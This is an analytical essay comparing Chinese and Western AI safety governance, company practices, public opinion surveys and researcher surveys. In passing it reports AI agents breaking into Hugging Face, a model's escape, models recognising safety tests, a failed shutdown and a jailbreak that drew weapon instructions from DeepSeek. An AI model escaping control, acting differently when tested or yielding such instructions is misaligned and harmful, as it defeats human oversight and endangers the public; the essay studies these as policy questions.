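The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the best-known attempt to compare companies' safety practices. A panel of seven experts, including Stuart Russell and the Chinese researcher Yi Zeng, graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. Overall, Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C, Z.ai and Alibaba a D-, and DeepSeek an F. All three Chinese companies got an F for risk assessment, which covers testing for dangerous capabilities, while Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+. The panel did not grade Moonshot or Tencent.

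A company's nationality does not reliably predict its overall grade. The American company xAI and the French company Mistral also failed, and xAI scored below both Z.ai and Alibaba. The Chinese companies did best on current harms, where Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C- and Meta got a D-.

The main objection to the Index is that it rewards publication more than practice. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) explains that the grades rest largely on public documents and reporting, along with a survey that Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer. A company that tested its models thoroughly but disclosed nothing could still get an F. Half of the ten indicators for information sharing concern voluntary actions, such as signing the European Union's code of practice or answering the institute's own survey. The list omits any commitments that Chinese companies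 have made to one another.

This objection is fair, but it explains Alibaba's and DeepSeek's grades better than Z.ai's. Z.ai answered the survey, which covered safety practices and outside testing before release, so it could have described unpublished work, but it still got an F for risk assessment. The June cut-off may matter more, because Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 only shortly before that date or after it.

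### What Chinese rules require

A company that offers a generative AI model to the Chinese public generally has to register and test it first. These tests are mostly about content, such as whether the model produces political material that the authorities have banned. A model could therefore pass them and still be very good at hacking into hospital computer systems. SemiAnalysis found that the binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and do not require frontier developers to assess risks based on a model's capabilities.

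Rules for public services also take effect too late to prevent some of the worst accidents. The OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model, and a Chinese company would probably not have had to register a similar model.

A Chinese government policy issued in May requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, according to The Tribune's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Officials are also drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI expects to be the first of its kind in the world. The standard could fill a gap in the September edition of China's AI safety framework, which names risks such as deceiving evaluators but, according to SemiAnalysis, imposes no mandatory duties linked to a model's capability. Outsiders will learn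 from the new standard only if developers have to publish their results.

Chinese rules already require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. Colville notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal requirement for public disclosure either. But in July the public first heard about the break-in from the victim, Hugging Face, and Colville thinks a Chinese victim would be a less reliable source. Z.ai's experience somewhat supports his concern about official control. The company had kept a public list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, all of which it said were already public. It then removed the list and said it would publish future findings through state databases.

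Chinese regulators may therefore know about incidents that haven't been made public. That would help them write better rules, but an engineer at Moonshot can't learn from an accident at Alibaba if Alibaba reports it only to the regulator.

Chinese companies rely on these rules more than American ones do. Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks* notes that many of China's safeguards come from the government rather than from companies' voluntary commitments. The Future of Life Institute's Index describes leaving everything to the government as "complete passivity" in the face of existential risk. It also criticises Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or abandoning pledges to pause development, so a Chinese company could reply that laws are more dependable than voluntary pledges. This is a good argument where a binding rule exists, but China does not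 yet have one for most frontier risks.

### Promises and public bodies

In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) argued that Chinese and US companies were making increasingly similar voluntary promises. DeepSeek says it carries out safety assessments and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model, throughout development. Alibaba's principles include human oversight, and Tencent says it has a safety framework covering data, algorithms and operations. Outsiders can check very little of this without published results.

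The framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI is more specific and tells developers to halt work on red-zone models. It is voluntary, however, and the Index found that Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not published frameworks of their own. The laboratory's ideas could still become official standards, because its head, Zhou Bowen, also chairs the AI safety group of TC260, a national standards committee.

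The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology has run the most regularly updated Chinese safety tests since 2024. ChinAI attributes this partly to the academy's work with an industry alliance that persuades companies to take part. The tests haven't always focused on frontier risks. According to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, earlier topics included a model's "appeal for power", but the May 2025 update reported only how often models make things up. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led benchmark that also covers invented answers, along with data leaks. ChinAI's *Around the Horn (26th episode)* lists the academy's tests for the second quarter of 2026, which cover agents similar to OpenClaw, a topic closer to American laboratories' concerns.

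China also has a counterpart to the British and American testing institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the association did not appear to be set up to test models at the time. It mainly represented China abroad and also advised the government. Several of its members do test models, including Shanghai AI Laboratory and the academy, though the quality of their tests is sometimes unclear.

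The association seems to have changed little since. In October 2026, ChinaTalk described it as a network of people employed at other institutions, launched without its own budget or staff. Such a network can share its members' findings, but it would struggle to test each new Chinese model within a week or two of release, which is how quickly the British institute tested Kimi K3.

Chinese companies do not appear to have announced any joint testing in November 2026. The closest example is Alibaba's September comparison, in which it tested its competitors' models. Regularly testing one another's models would require few resources, and rivals have a strong incentive to find each other's faults.

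### Money and careers

ChinaTalk argues that the main bottleneck for Chinese AI safety is a lack of money, not ideology. Its author met many talented people in Beijing who were eager to work on safety full-time, but there were no jobs for them outside poorly funded doctoral programmes and a handful of other positions. A graduate who worries about AI in San Francisco or London can make a well-paid career of it, while one in China is expected to find a "real" job and keep safety as a hobby.

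Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, while American ones received $557 billion, roughly 27 times as much. American billionaires have only about four times the total wealth of Chinese ones, so a shortage of rich people can't explain most of the difference. Individuals gave 67 per cent of the American money but only 22 per cent of the Chinese money. Companies gave most of the rest in China. Health and education received more than 60 per cent of Chinese donations. ChinaTalk estimates that Western donors spend $250 million to $600 million a year on AI safety.

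Two laws from 2016 help explain the Chinese figures. The Charity Law puts charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party. The other requires foreign nonprofits to register an office in China or work through an approved partner, under the supervision of the public-security authorities. Many Chinese nonprofits had been getting 80 to 90 per cent of their money from abroad, but in the years after the laws they came to get about that share from within China.

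This leaves most safety work to state-backed institutions that have other responsibilities. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, also build models. ChinaTalk praises some of their work but argues that a state institution is less likely than a small nonprofit to let a young researcher spend years on an idea that officials do not yet consider important.

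The argument explains well why China has no equivalent of METR. It is less convincing about the developers, because Alibaba and Tencent do not need a donor to pay for tests that cost a few thousand dollars. A lack of careers in evaluation could still make it harder for the companies to hire experienced evaluators, since China has trained so few.

Independent safety groups are short of money partly because the Party does not want private donors setting the political agenda, so money and ideology are hard to separate. ChinaTalk accepts that Beijing would probably not allow large-scale foreign funding even if it were fully convinced of the danger. But a government that distrusts independent organisations may still believe in AI risk, and ChinaTalk is mainly arguing against people who think China doesn't care.

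### Research and testing that outsiders miss

Chinese safety research has grown quickly despite the shortage of money. Concordia AI's database recorded a couple of papers a month in 2023 and 50 or 60 a month by the middle of 2026, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. Shanghai AI Laboratory accounts for about a tenth of the papers in the database. The increase is good evidence that more people in China are working on safety, but a university can publish a paper about deceptive models without any company testing its next release for deception.

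Some Chinese companies also appear to do safety work that they do not publish. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for frontier risks internally, and Alibaba, Z.ai and Xiaomi have been building evaluation teams. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* reports that a researcher who trains agents at a Chinese laboratory said the team took some of its cues on safety from METR and similar Western institutions. Z.ai also warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it released the weights of GLM-5.3, so it must have examined what the model could do.

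Clement Neo, a co-founder of Neo Research, thinks Chinese laboratories have concentrated on capability benchmarks, while Western ones such as Anthropic have invested heavily in alignment, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Anthropic's investment did not stop Claude 4.5 Opus from recognising when it was being tested, which it did more often than any other model Neo examined.

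Testing doesn't guarantee that a company fixes what it finds. In its technical papers, DeepSeek reported a jailbreak rate up to three times as high as those of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*. DeepSeek said that a separate risk-control system solved the problem. The China Media Project, a research group, then jailbroke the model on DeepSeek's website, where that system was presumably running, and easily obtained instructions for making anthrax and explosives.

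### What silence can mean

A developer that reports no danger may have a safe model, may not have looked properly, or may have kept quiet. How much an outsider can learn from the silence depends on how likely the developer would have been to report a danger if there were one. That probability is

r = t × f × q

where t is the chance that the developer runs a suitable test, f is the chance that the test finds the danger, and q is the chance that the developer then publishes it. If an outsider starts by thinking that the model is dangerous with probability p, and hears nothing, the estimate should change to

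p × (1 − r) ÷ (1 − p × r)

Suppose, with invented figures, that an outsider sees a 50 per cent chance that a model is dangerous, and that a good test finds the danger 80 per cent of the time. One developer tests 95 per cent of its models and publishes 90 per cent of the dangers it finds, so it would report a real danger about 68 per cent of the time. If it reports none, the outsider should lower the estimate to 24 per cent. Another developer tests half of its models and publishes a tenth of the dangers it finds, so it would report a real danger only 4 per cent of the time. If it reports none, the estimate should fall only to 49 per cent. Even if the model were perfectly safe, an outsider would learn almost nothing from this developer's silence.

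Better testing alone would not help the outsider much. If the second developer tested every model but still published only a tenth of what it found, r would rise to 8 per cent and the estimate would fall to 48. The developer would know far more, so private testing is still worth doing. The same calculation applies to American companies that publish little about their agents' accidents.

A published test that found nothing is much better evidence than silence if the developer explains how many runs it did, how much compute each one used and how hard it tried to bring out the model's abilities. Even then, a model may behave well only because it recognises the test, as Fangcun warned about V4.1 Flash. A developer that wants to keep its results private could at least publish a list of the tests it ran, so that outsiders could see which dangers it had looked for.

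## How public and expert concern about AI differs between countries

In polls, people in China report far more trust in AI than Americans do, which fits Eric Xu's comment that the Chinese market has a weaker sense of AI risk. But the main surveys of the Chinese public focus on trust and benefits and include very few questions about cyber attacks or loss of control. People in several countries with no frontier developer are also about as worried as Americans, so a capability gap is a poor explanation for differences in public concern.

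### What people say about AI in general

Edelman, an American communications firm, runs a yearly survey of trust. Axios' *Trust in AI is much higher in China than in the U.S* reports that 72 per cent of Chinese respondents to one edition said they trusted AI, compared with 32 per cent of Americans. Trust was also higher in much of the developing world than in the United States.

The polling company Ipsos asks people separately whether AI products excite them and whether AI makes them nervous. In 2025, an average of 52 per cent of people across 30 countries said they were excited and 53 per cent said they were nervous, according to Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*. These figures add up to 105 per cent, so on average at least 5 per cent of people said they were both.

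Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that, among the 32 countries in the 2026 edition, Americans were the most likely to expect AI to make their country's economy worse. People in Canada, Australia and Great Britain were also more nervous and less excited about AI than those in most other countries. Most Americans thought AI's effect on society today was mixed, while 35 per cent called it negative and 10 per cent positive.

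Ipsos also asks people whether the benefits of AI outweigh its drawbacks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review of the field, reports that the share of people who agreed rose between 2022 and 2025 by 9 percentage points in China, 12 in Germany, 10 in France and 5 in Great Britain. Opinion of AI has therefore also improved outside China, including in Germany, where it was much less favourable to begin with.

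A study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG has the largest sample. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. According to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, the fieldwork ran from November 2024 to January 2025, and more than half of the respondents were unwilling to trust AI. Trust was highest in emerging economies. Australians were the least likely to agree that the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, at 30 per cent, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*.

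For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), the American polling organisation Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries, not including China, whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. About half of Americans and Italians were more concerned, against 19 per cent of Indians and 16 per cent of South Koreans, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). The other Indians and South Koreans were not necessarily more excited, because they could also answer "both equally".

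Americans have become more concerned about AI. In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in late June 2026, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about it, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Only 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent felt both equally. The survey ended two weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the break-in cannot have caused the rise.

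### Extinction and a pause

In mid-September 2026 the polling firm Public First asked 12,407 adults much more relevant questions in a survey for the news site Politico. The survey covered only Western countries: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain.

In the American part of the poll, 78 per cent of respondents saw at least some risk that AI would destroy humanity. 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом* reports that 17 per cent called it almost certain, 20 per cent saw a significant risk, 26 per cent a moderate one and 15 per cent a very small one, while 7 per cent saw no risk. The 78 per cent therefore includes both people who expect a catastrophe and people who think one is barely possible.

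According to Sputnik, 48 per cent of Americans agreed that developers should pause work on more advanced systems, and 31 per cent wanted them to continue. The question gave a reason for each choice, and the reason for pausing was that today's systems are already advanced enough. Someone could accept that reason without believing that AI might kill people.

72news.ru reports that 51 per cent of people in Britain, 50 in Canada, 48 in France and 45 in Germany see such risks. These figures probably show support for a pause instead, because the site's American figure, 47.7 per cent, matches the share of Americans who support a pause, not the 78 per cent who see a risk of extinction.

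The poll did not include these questions in China, and the Edelman and Ipsos figures for China cannot replace them, because someone can trust a chatbot to translate a letter and still fear an AI system that nobody can switch off. The surveys show that Chinese people like AI more than Americans do, but not whether they worry less about loss of control.

### Whether distance from the frontier lowers concern

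People in countries further behind than China are not consistently less worried about AI, as they would be if a capability gap lowered public concern. India and South Korea have no company at the frontier, and few people in either country are more concerned than excited. But Italians were as concerned as Americans, although Italy is also well behind China. Australia has no frontier developer either, and its people had the least favourable view of AI's benefits of the 47 countries in the Melbourne study. Canadians were slightly more likely than Americans to want a pause.

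These exceptions show that people don't always worry less the further their country is from the frontier. Distance could still have a weaker effect, because countries differ in many other ways and a handful of comparisons can't control for all of them.

Most people also have a poor idea of which country leads in AI. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* reports that Americans are three times as likely to say China is more advanced in AI as to say the United States is, though many are unsure. If people worried more when they thought their own country was ahead, the belief that China is ahead should have made Americans calmer.

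The American public's worry about AI does not seem to come from expecting faster progress than experts do. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) cites the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a forecasting survey in which the public expected less progress than experts on 71 per cent of questions. Experts thought generative AI would assist with 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate was 10 per cent. Yet in a 2025 Pew survey, 56 per cent of AI experts and only 17 per cent of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

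Xu said that people in China, as well as model developers, might be unable to sense the risk. The surveys are some evidence that distance is not the reason in the public's case. Hardly any Americans have watched an unreleased model misbehave, and they learn about such incidents from the news, as people in Milan or Shanghai can.

The surveys provide much less evidence about developers. Engineers at OpenAI may have read the agents' messages to one another, which engineers at Moonshot have not seen. Finding out whether this affects their concern would require asking staff at American and Chinese laboratories the same questions, preferably before and after an incident at one of them. All 1,171 signatories of July's open letter on pacing worked at frontier companies, but a petition doesn't record how many of their colleagues read it and declined to sign.

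### Trust, growth and jobs

Low trust in government regulation may explain some of Americans' anxiety about AI, because people may worry less about a powerful technology if they expect somebody competent to control it. Stanford HAI reports that only 31 per cent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI, the lowest share of any country surveyed. The average was 54 per cent, and the shares in Singapore and Indonesia were 81 and 76 per cent.

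General trust in institutions explains these differences less well. Edelman (2026) calculates a Trust Index for 28 countries by averaging the percentages of people who trust business, government, the media and non-governmental organisations. China and the United Arab Emirates tied for first place with a score of 80. The next table compares the index with Pew's results for four of the many countries that both surveys covered, two among the most concerned in Pew's ranking and two among the least.

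| Country | Trust Index, 2026 | More concerned than excited about AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| India | 74 | 19% |
| Italy | 50 | About 50% |
| United States | 47 | About 50% |
| South Korea | 46 | 16% |

South Korea shows that a country can have low concern about AI without high trust in its institutions. South Koreans trust their institutions no more than Americans do, but they are about a third as likely to be mainly concerned about AI. India and the United States do fit a pattern in which higher trust goes with lower concern, and the four countries in the table are too few to rule out that general tendency.

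Trust in technology companies might matter more than trust in institutions as a whole. Jones (2026) reports in *Trust in tech companies dropped globally* that trust in these companies fell by 3 percentage points worldwide going into 2026, but rose in a few countries, including China. This fits the more favourable Chinese view of AI. But the causation could easily be reversed, since people who enjoy a company's AI products may come to trust the company.

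Economic optimism fits more of the evidence. Ipsos found that the countries most excited about AI tended to have a better economic outlook, and the Melbourne study found more trust in AI in emerging economies. People whose lives have improved quickly alongside new technology have some reason to expect AI to help too. But the link may be partly circular, because people who like AI also tend to expect it to help the economy. South Korea, a rich country with slow growth, is again an exception. So is Germany, where the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI rose by 12 points over three years when the economy barely grew.

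China and India both have high trust and have grown quickly for decades, so comparing national averages can't separate the effect of trust on attitudes to AI from the effect of growth. A pollster would have to compare individuals within China, for example by checking whether people whose incomes have stagnated are less keen on AI than their neighbours.

Fear for jobs helps to explain why Americans are so negative. Most of them are pessimistic about AI's effect on the job market, and Ipsos found this view more common in the United States than in most of the 32 countries. Edelman (2025) describes deep unease about employment and a poor understanding of what consumers gain, based on a poll in Brazil, China, Germany, Britain and the United States. A worker who expects to lose their job to AI will tell Pew that they are more concerned than excited, whatever they think about AI agents escaping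 from a laboratory. Some of the difference in general concern between countries therefore probably reflects worry about work rather than about frontier safety risks.

### Experience, news and culture

More than half of employees in the Melbourne study's 47 countries said they used AI at work, and this experience might make people more relaxed about it. But wider use has evidently not had the same effect everywhere. Americans became more concerned between 2021 and 2026, as AI chatbots became an everyday tool, while Germans and French people became more positive during much of the same period. AI researchers, who have a lot of experience with AI, are more optimistic about its benefits than the public, but people who dislike AI are also less likely to make a career of it.

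Heavy news coverage of AI's dangers may explain some of the result in Politico's poll. Public First interviewed Americans between 13 and 15 September, starting the day after Dario Amodei published his call to slow down. That same week, two Anthropic employees put the chance of AI destroying humanity within ten years at 10 per cent. Measuring how much the coverage raised the figures would require answers to the same questions from a quieter month.

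A shared English-language press could also help explain why Americans, Australians, Canadians and Britons give similar answers to Ipsos, but India has a large English-language press too, and Indians are much less concerned. Chinese readers have access to the warnings too, since Chinese writers have passed on the main Western arguments about loss of control largely intact.

The best-known cultural explanation comes from a New York Times article by Lily Kuo, which Singapore's Straits Times ran as *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026). It contrasts Western visions of apocalypse with a Chinese view of AI as part of nature, and says that warnings of doom feel remote and distinctly Western to many people in China. It also suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by pulling the plug, cutting off the internet and rounding up whoever was responsible.

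The second part is about confidence in the state, and it can be checked separately from Chinese philosophy. People who believe that their government could shut down a dangerous system have less reason to fear it. They may be wrong. In September, OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed on one of its own training runs, and no government can reach every copy of an open-weight model.

Culture in the broader sense is harder to test because almost any difference between two countries can be called cultural. The low figures in South Korea and India, which share little cultural history, don't support an explanation specific to China. Respondents in Italy and the United States gave Pew almost the same answer despite their different religious and political traditions. Culture also changes too slowly to explain why American concern rose by 15 points in five years. It may still affect which stories people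 find convincing, but the surveys give little reason to treat it as the main cause.

### What AI researchers think

AI researchers know more about the technology than the public does, so a comparison of researchers in China and the United States would be better evidence about risk perception. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, conducts the largest long-running survey of AI researchers. It published the fourth round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, but the researchers answered in December 2024. That was before DeepSeek's R1 and well before any of the 2026 incidents, so their answers are not a reaction to either.

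Portfolio reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. AI Impacts received 2,052 responses, a rate of about 10 per cent, and analysed 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

The main question was how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier. The average was higher, at 18.3 per cent, because some people gave very high probabilities. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

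Worried researchers may have been more willing to answer. Suppose that those who put the risk at 10 per cent or more were twice as likely to reply as everyone else. Their true share, s, would then satisfy

2s ÷ (1 + s) = 0.51

which gives about 34 per cent instead of 51. That would still be a third of the field. The bias could also run the other way, since staff at frontier companies publish less at these conferences and are probably underrepresented. According to Xu, they are the people who can best sense the danger.

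The published summaries of the survey do not break down the answers by country or say how many respondents were in China, so they can't show whether Chinese researchers are more or less worried than American ones. A useful breakdown would also need enough respondents from each country, because a result from 100 people has a margin of error of about plus or minus 10 percentage points.

AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, compared regions but had only 352 respondents. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Asian researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task within about 30 years, while North Americans expected it to take about 74. The paper grouped people by where they had been undergraduates, so some of the Asian group may well have been working in California. The comparison also measured expected timing rather than concern, and someone can expect powerful AI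 soon and look forward to it. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people from countries further from the frontier expect advanced AI to arrive later.

The wording of a question can affect researchers' forecasts at least as much as their region does. In the latest survey, researchers estimated an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked when machines could take over every occupation, they said 2098. The estimates for these similar-sounding events are 56 years apart, a larger gap than the one between Asian and North American researchers in 2016.

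Survey results depend just as much on how the question about danger is asked. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that let researchers name their own greatest worry. Only 3 per cent named the threat of out-of-control AI to human existence. Malicious use came up in 11 per cent of answers, misuse in 10, misinformation in 9 and jobs in 7. This is consistent with AI Impacts' findings, because a person may think extinction has a 10 per cent chance and still worry more about something already happening. In AI Impacts' survey, 83 per cent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and about 45 per cent said the same of powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

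Researchers who see a serious risk disagree about what to do. When AI Impacts asked researchers what speed of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 34 per cent a slower one and 29 per cent the present one. Some who put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent presumably think faster progress will do more good than harm. A Chinese company that wants to speed up may therefore take the danger as seriously as an American one that wants to slow down.

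There is more agreement about safety research. In 2016, 47 per cent of AI researchers thought the field should give safety a higher priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported 68 per cent, and in AI Impacts' latest survey 72 per cent wanted more safety research. The questions and samples differ somewhat, but most of the increase came before ChatGPT was released, so researchers wanted more work on safety before they had seen a highly capable model.

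### How far the answers can be compared

Online surveys in China, India and Indonesia tend to reach city residents who are richer and better educated than average. They probably use AI more and expect to gain more from it, so the surveys may exaggerate how much the whole population likes it. The bias is smaller in the United States, where almost everyone is online. Some of the difference between Chinese and American survey results must come from this bias, but nobody can say how much without a good rural sample.

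Chinese respondents may also be careful about what they say. This is a serious problem for Edelman's Trust Index, which asks people directly about their government and media. Questions about AI are less sensitive, although the government promotes the technology heavily. Caution alone seems unlikely to explain the gap in trust in AI between China and the United States. If only 32 per cent of Chinese respondents really trusted AI, as in the United States, nearly six in ten of the rest would have had to claim a trust they didn't feel to produce the reported 72 per cent.

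Translation also makes survey answers harder to compare across countries. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a question about whether AI is "safe" could make one person think of a model escaping control and another of stolen personal data. Even with a perfect translation, people in different countries may use a rating scale differently, and some may choose the middle option out of habit.

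Questions that mix benefits with risks are the biggest obstacle to using these surveys to judge Xu's claim. A respondent in Shanghai who says the benefits outweigh the drawbacks may see little danger, or may see a great deal and expect even larger benefits. Pollsters could distinguish these two views by asking the Chinese public Politico's question about extinction and a separate question about benefits. They should also ask whether people have heard of the Hugging Face break-in, since someone who hasn't may be unworried only for that reason.

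## Whether Chinese concern has grown with Chinese capability

Between 2024 and 2026, official Chinese warnings about loss of control grew stronger and came from more senior officials, while Chinese models improved rapidly. This fits Eric Xu's suggestion that people must reach a certain level of capability before they can sense the danger. But the first official warning came four months before DeepSeek released R1, and some Chinese scientists had already been worried for years.

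### The safety frameworks

The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, oversaw the country's first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. According to Reuters, officials wrote that they could not rule out that a future AI would obtain resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control.

Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes the main changes as a finer classification of risks and a system for grading them. On loss of control, the new version added the possibility of a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in an AI's intelligence before the AI began acquiring resources. It also made preventing loss of control a governing principle. An expert commentary on the regulator's website linked that principle to threats to human survival.

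The second version also covers nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and discusses the dangers of open-weight models (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). It asks developers to leave the final decision at critical stages to humans, and suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

None of this is binding, but it can lead to binding rules. The standards committee TC260, one of the two bodies that released the framework, turned the first version into a draft plan for technical standards in only four months. Ten days after the second version came out, it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks.

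The framework lists nearly thirty risks, so its inclusion of loss of control doesn't show how much officials worry about it. Sheehan and Singer note that control of political content has driven most of China's binding AI rules. The framework's acknowledgements name Alibaba and Huawei as contributors. Huawei therefore contributed to an official document that covers loss of control a year before its chairman said that Chinese developers might be unable to sense such risks.

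Version 3.0, from September 2026, warns of a "self-accelerating trend" and is more specific about agents. Some of the behaviour it lists resembles what OpenAI's agents did that summer, and the drafters may also have been thinking of Kimi K3's escape in August.

### Xi's speech

In his keynote address at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control" and told the authorities to pay close attention to its risks. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, calls this his first known reference to loss of control over AI specifically. He had used the phrase at a meeting of the Party leadership in January, but about future technologies in general.

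No other Chinese text on the subject has as much authority, because ministries and companies take their direction from the top leader. Xi asked for new laws, technical systems for monitoring risks and a way of responding to emergencies. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expects this to lead to more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies can publish. Xi did not ask anyone to slow down, and he repeated China's commitment to open-source AI.

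Arcesati cautions that Xi may not mean what Western safety researchers mean. When Chinese officials call a technology "controllable", they may be thinking of political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic suppliers. But she thinks Xi's distinction between risks inherent in AI and risks from its use could indicate more worry about unpredictable models.

Xi was not responding to OpenAI's admission about the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July, the day after the conference ended.

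### Chen's essay and the Party's journals

Writers in Party publications took different positions during 2026. *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* (2026), Yu Xiaohui's May article in the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, treated faster AI development as a strategic question for China. Yu runs the state academy that tests Chinese models for safety. Yang Jianlei's contribution to *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), published in another Party magazine in June, presented AI as a tool of production without consciousness or values of its own. Yang warned that panic about machines replacing people could lead to strategic misjudgements, and admitted that China still depended on others for high-end training chips.

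Three days after OpenAI's admission, *Qiushi*'s website published a very different commentary, Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026). Zhong wrote that more and more people see loss of control as a real risk. He blamed the break-in partly on American policy, which he said left AI to the market and neglected safety. He wanted leading companies to add guardrails and set clear limits on what agents may do, but he opposed giving up AI development.

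Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) reports on an essay of 13 September by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. His main concern was that "hostile forces" would use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours and divide society. He also warned about AI that finds flaws in computer systems, and named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as threats to critical infrastructure. Columnist Catherine Thorbecke notes in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that he did not mention human extinction.

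Chen speaks with authority on national security, and he called for China to strengthen all aspects of AI security. But his essay appeared in a magazine and created no new duties for developers. The essay is good evidence that the government fears what people might do with AI, especially American AI, but much weaker evidence that it fears AI systems themselves.

On 16 November, the journal *Qiushi* warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion" is a little ambiguous, and some Chinese readers understand it as a looser "intelligence burst".

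*Qiushi* is the Party's main theory journal, so an article there shows that the leadership considers an idea acceptable, and perhaps worth studying. Such an article isn't an order, and some readers may take it as only the journal's own view. The article also doesn't recommend slower development. Together, these texts give officials plenty of reasons to monitor and regulate AI, but no instruction to limit its capabilities.

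### What Chinese scientists have said

Several senior Chinese scientists were worried about AI risks before China had a model anywhere near as capable as today's. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* follows three of them.

Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wrote in 2015 about a machine "superbrain" that might improve itself recursively. He was mostly hopeful, but wasn't sure whether people would meet "angels or devils". In 2021 he co-wrote a paper on the security risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. The risks it discussed included models that nobody can interpret and machines that escape human control. Two years later he signed an international letter calling for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. By 2025 he preferred speeding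 up work on defences to slowing down work on AI, comparing defences to a shield and AI to a spear. His forecast for AGI stayed at about 2045 throughout, even though models improved greatly.

Zhou Bowen, who runs Shanghai AI Laboratory, began speaking publicly about safety more recently. He argues that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, which he calls the "AI-45° Law" because a graph of one against the other would then rise at 45 degrees. He has committed resources to this goal, and his laboratory produces much of China's best work on testing for dangerous capabilities. Huang's academy has done relatively little safety research.

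Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University helped found the field of AI in China in the 1970s. In a 2022 speech, before ChatGPT came out, he said people had expected to lose control of robots only when machines became about as intelligent as humans, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He meant that neural networks are unreliable and hard to explain, not that they were deliberately escaping human control. His point is still a direct argument against waiting for a higher level of capability, made four years before Xu's remark. Zhang is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, so he has a financial reason to make this argument.

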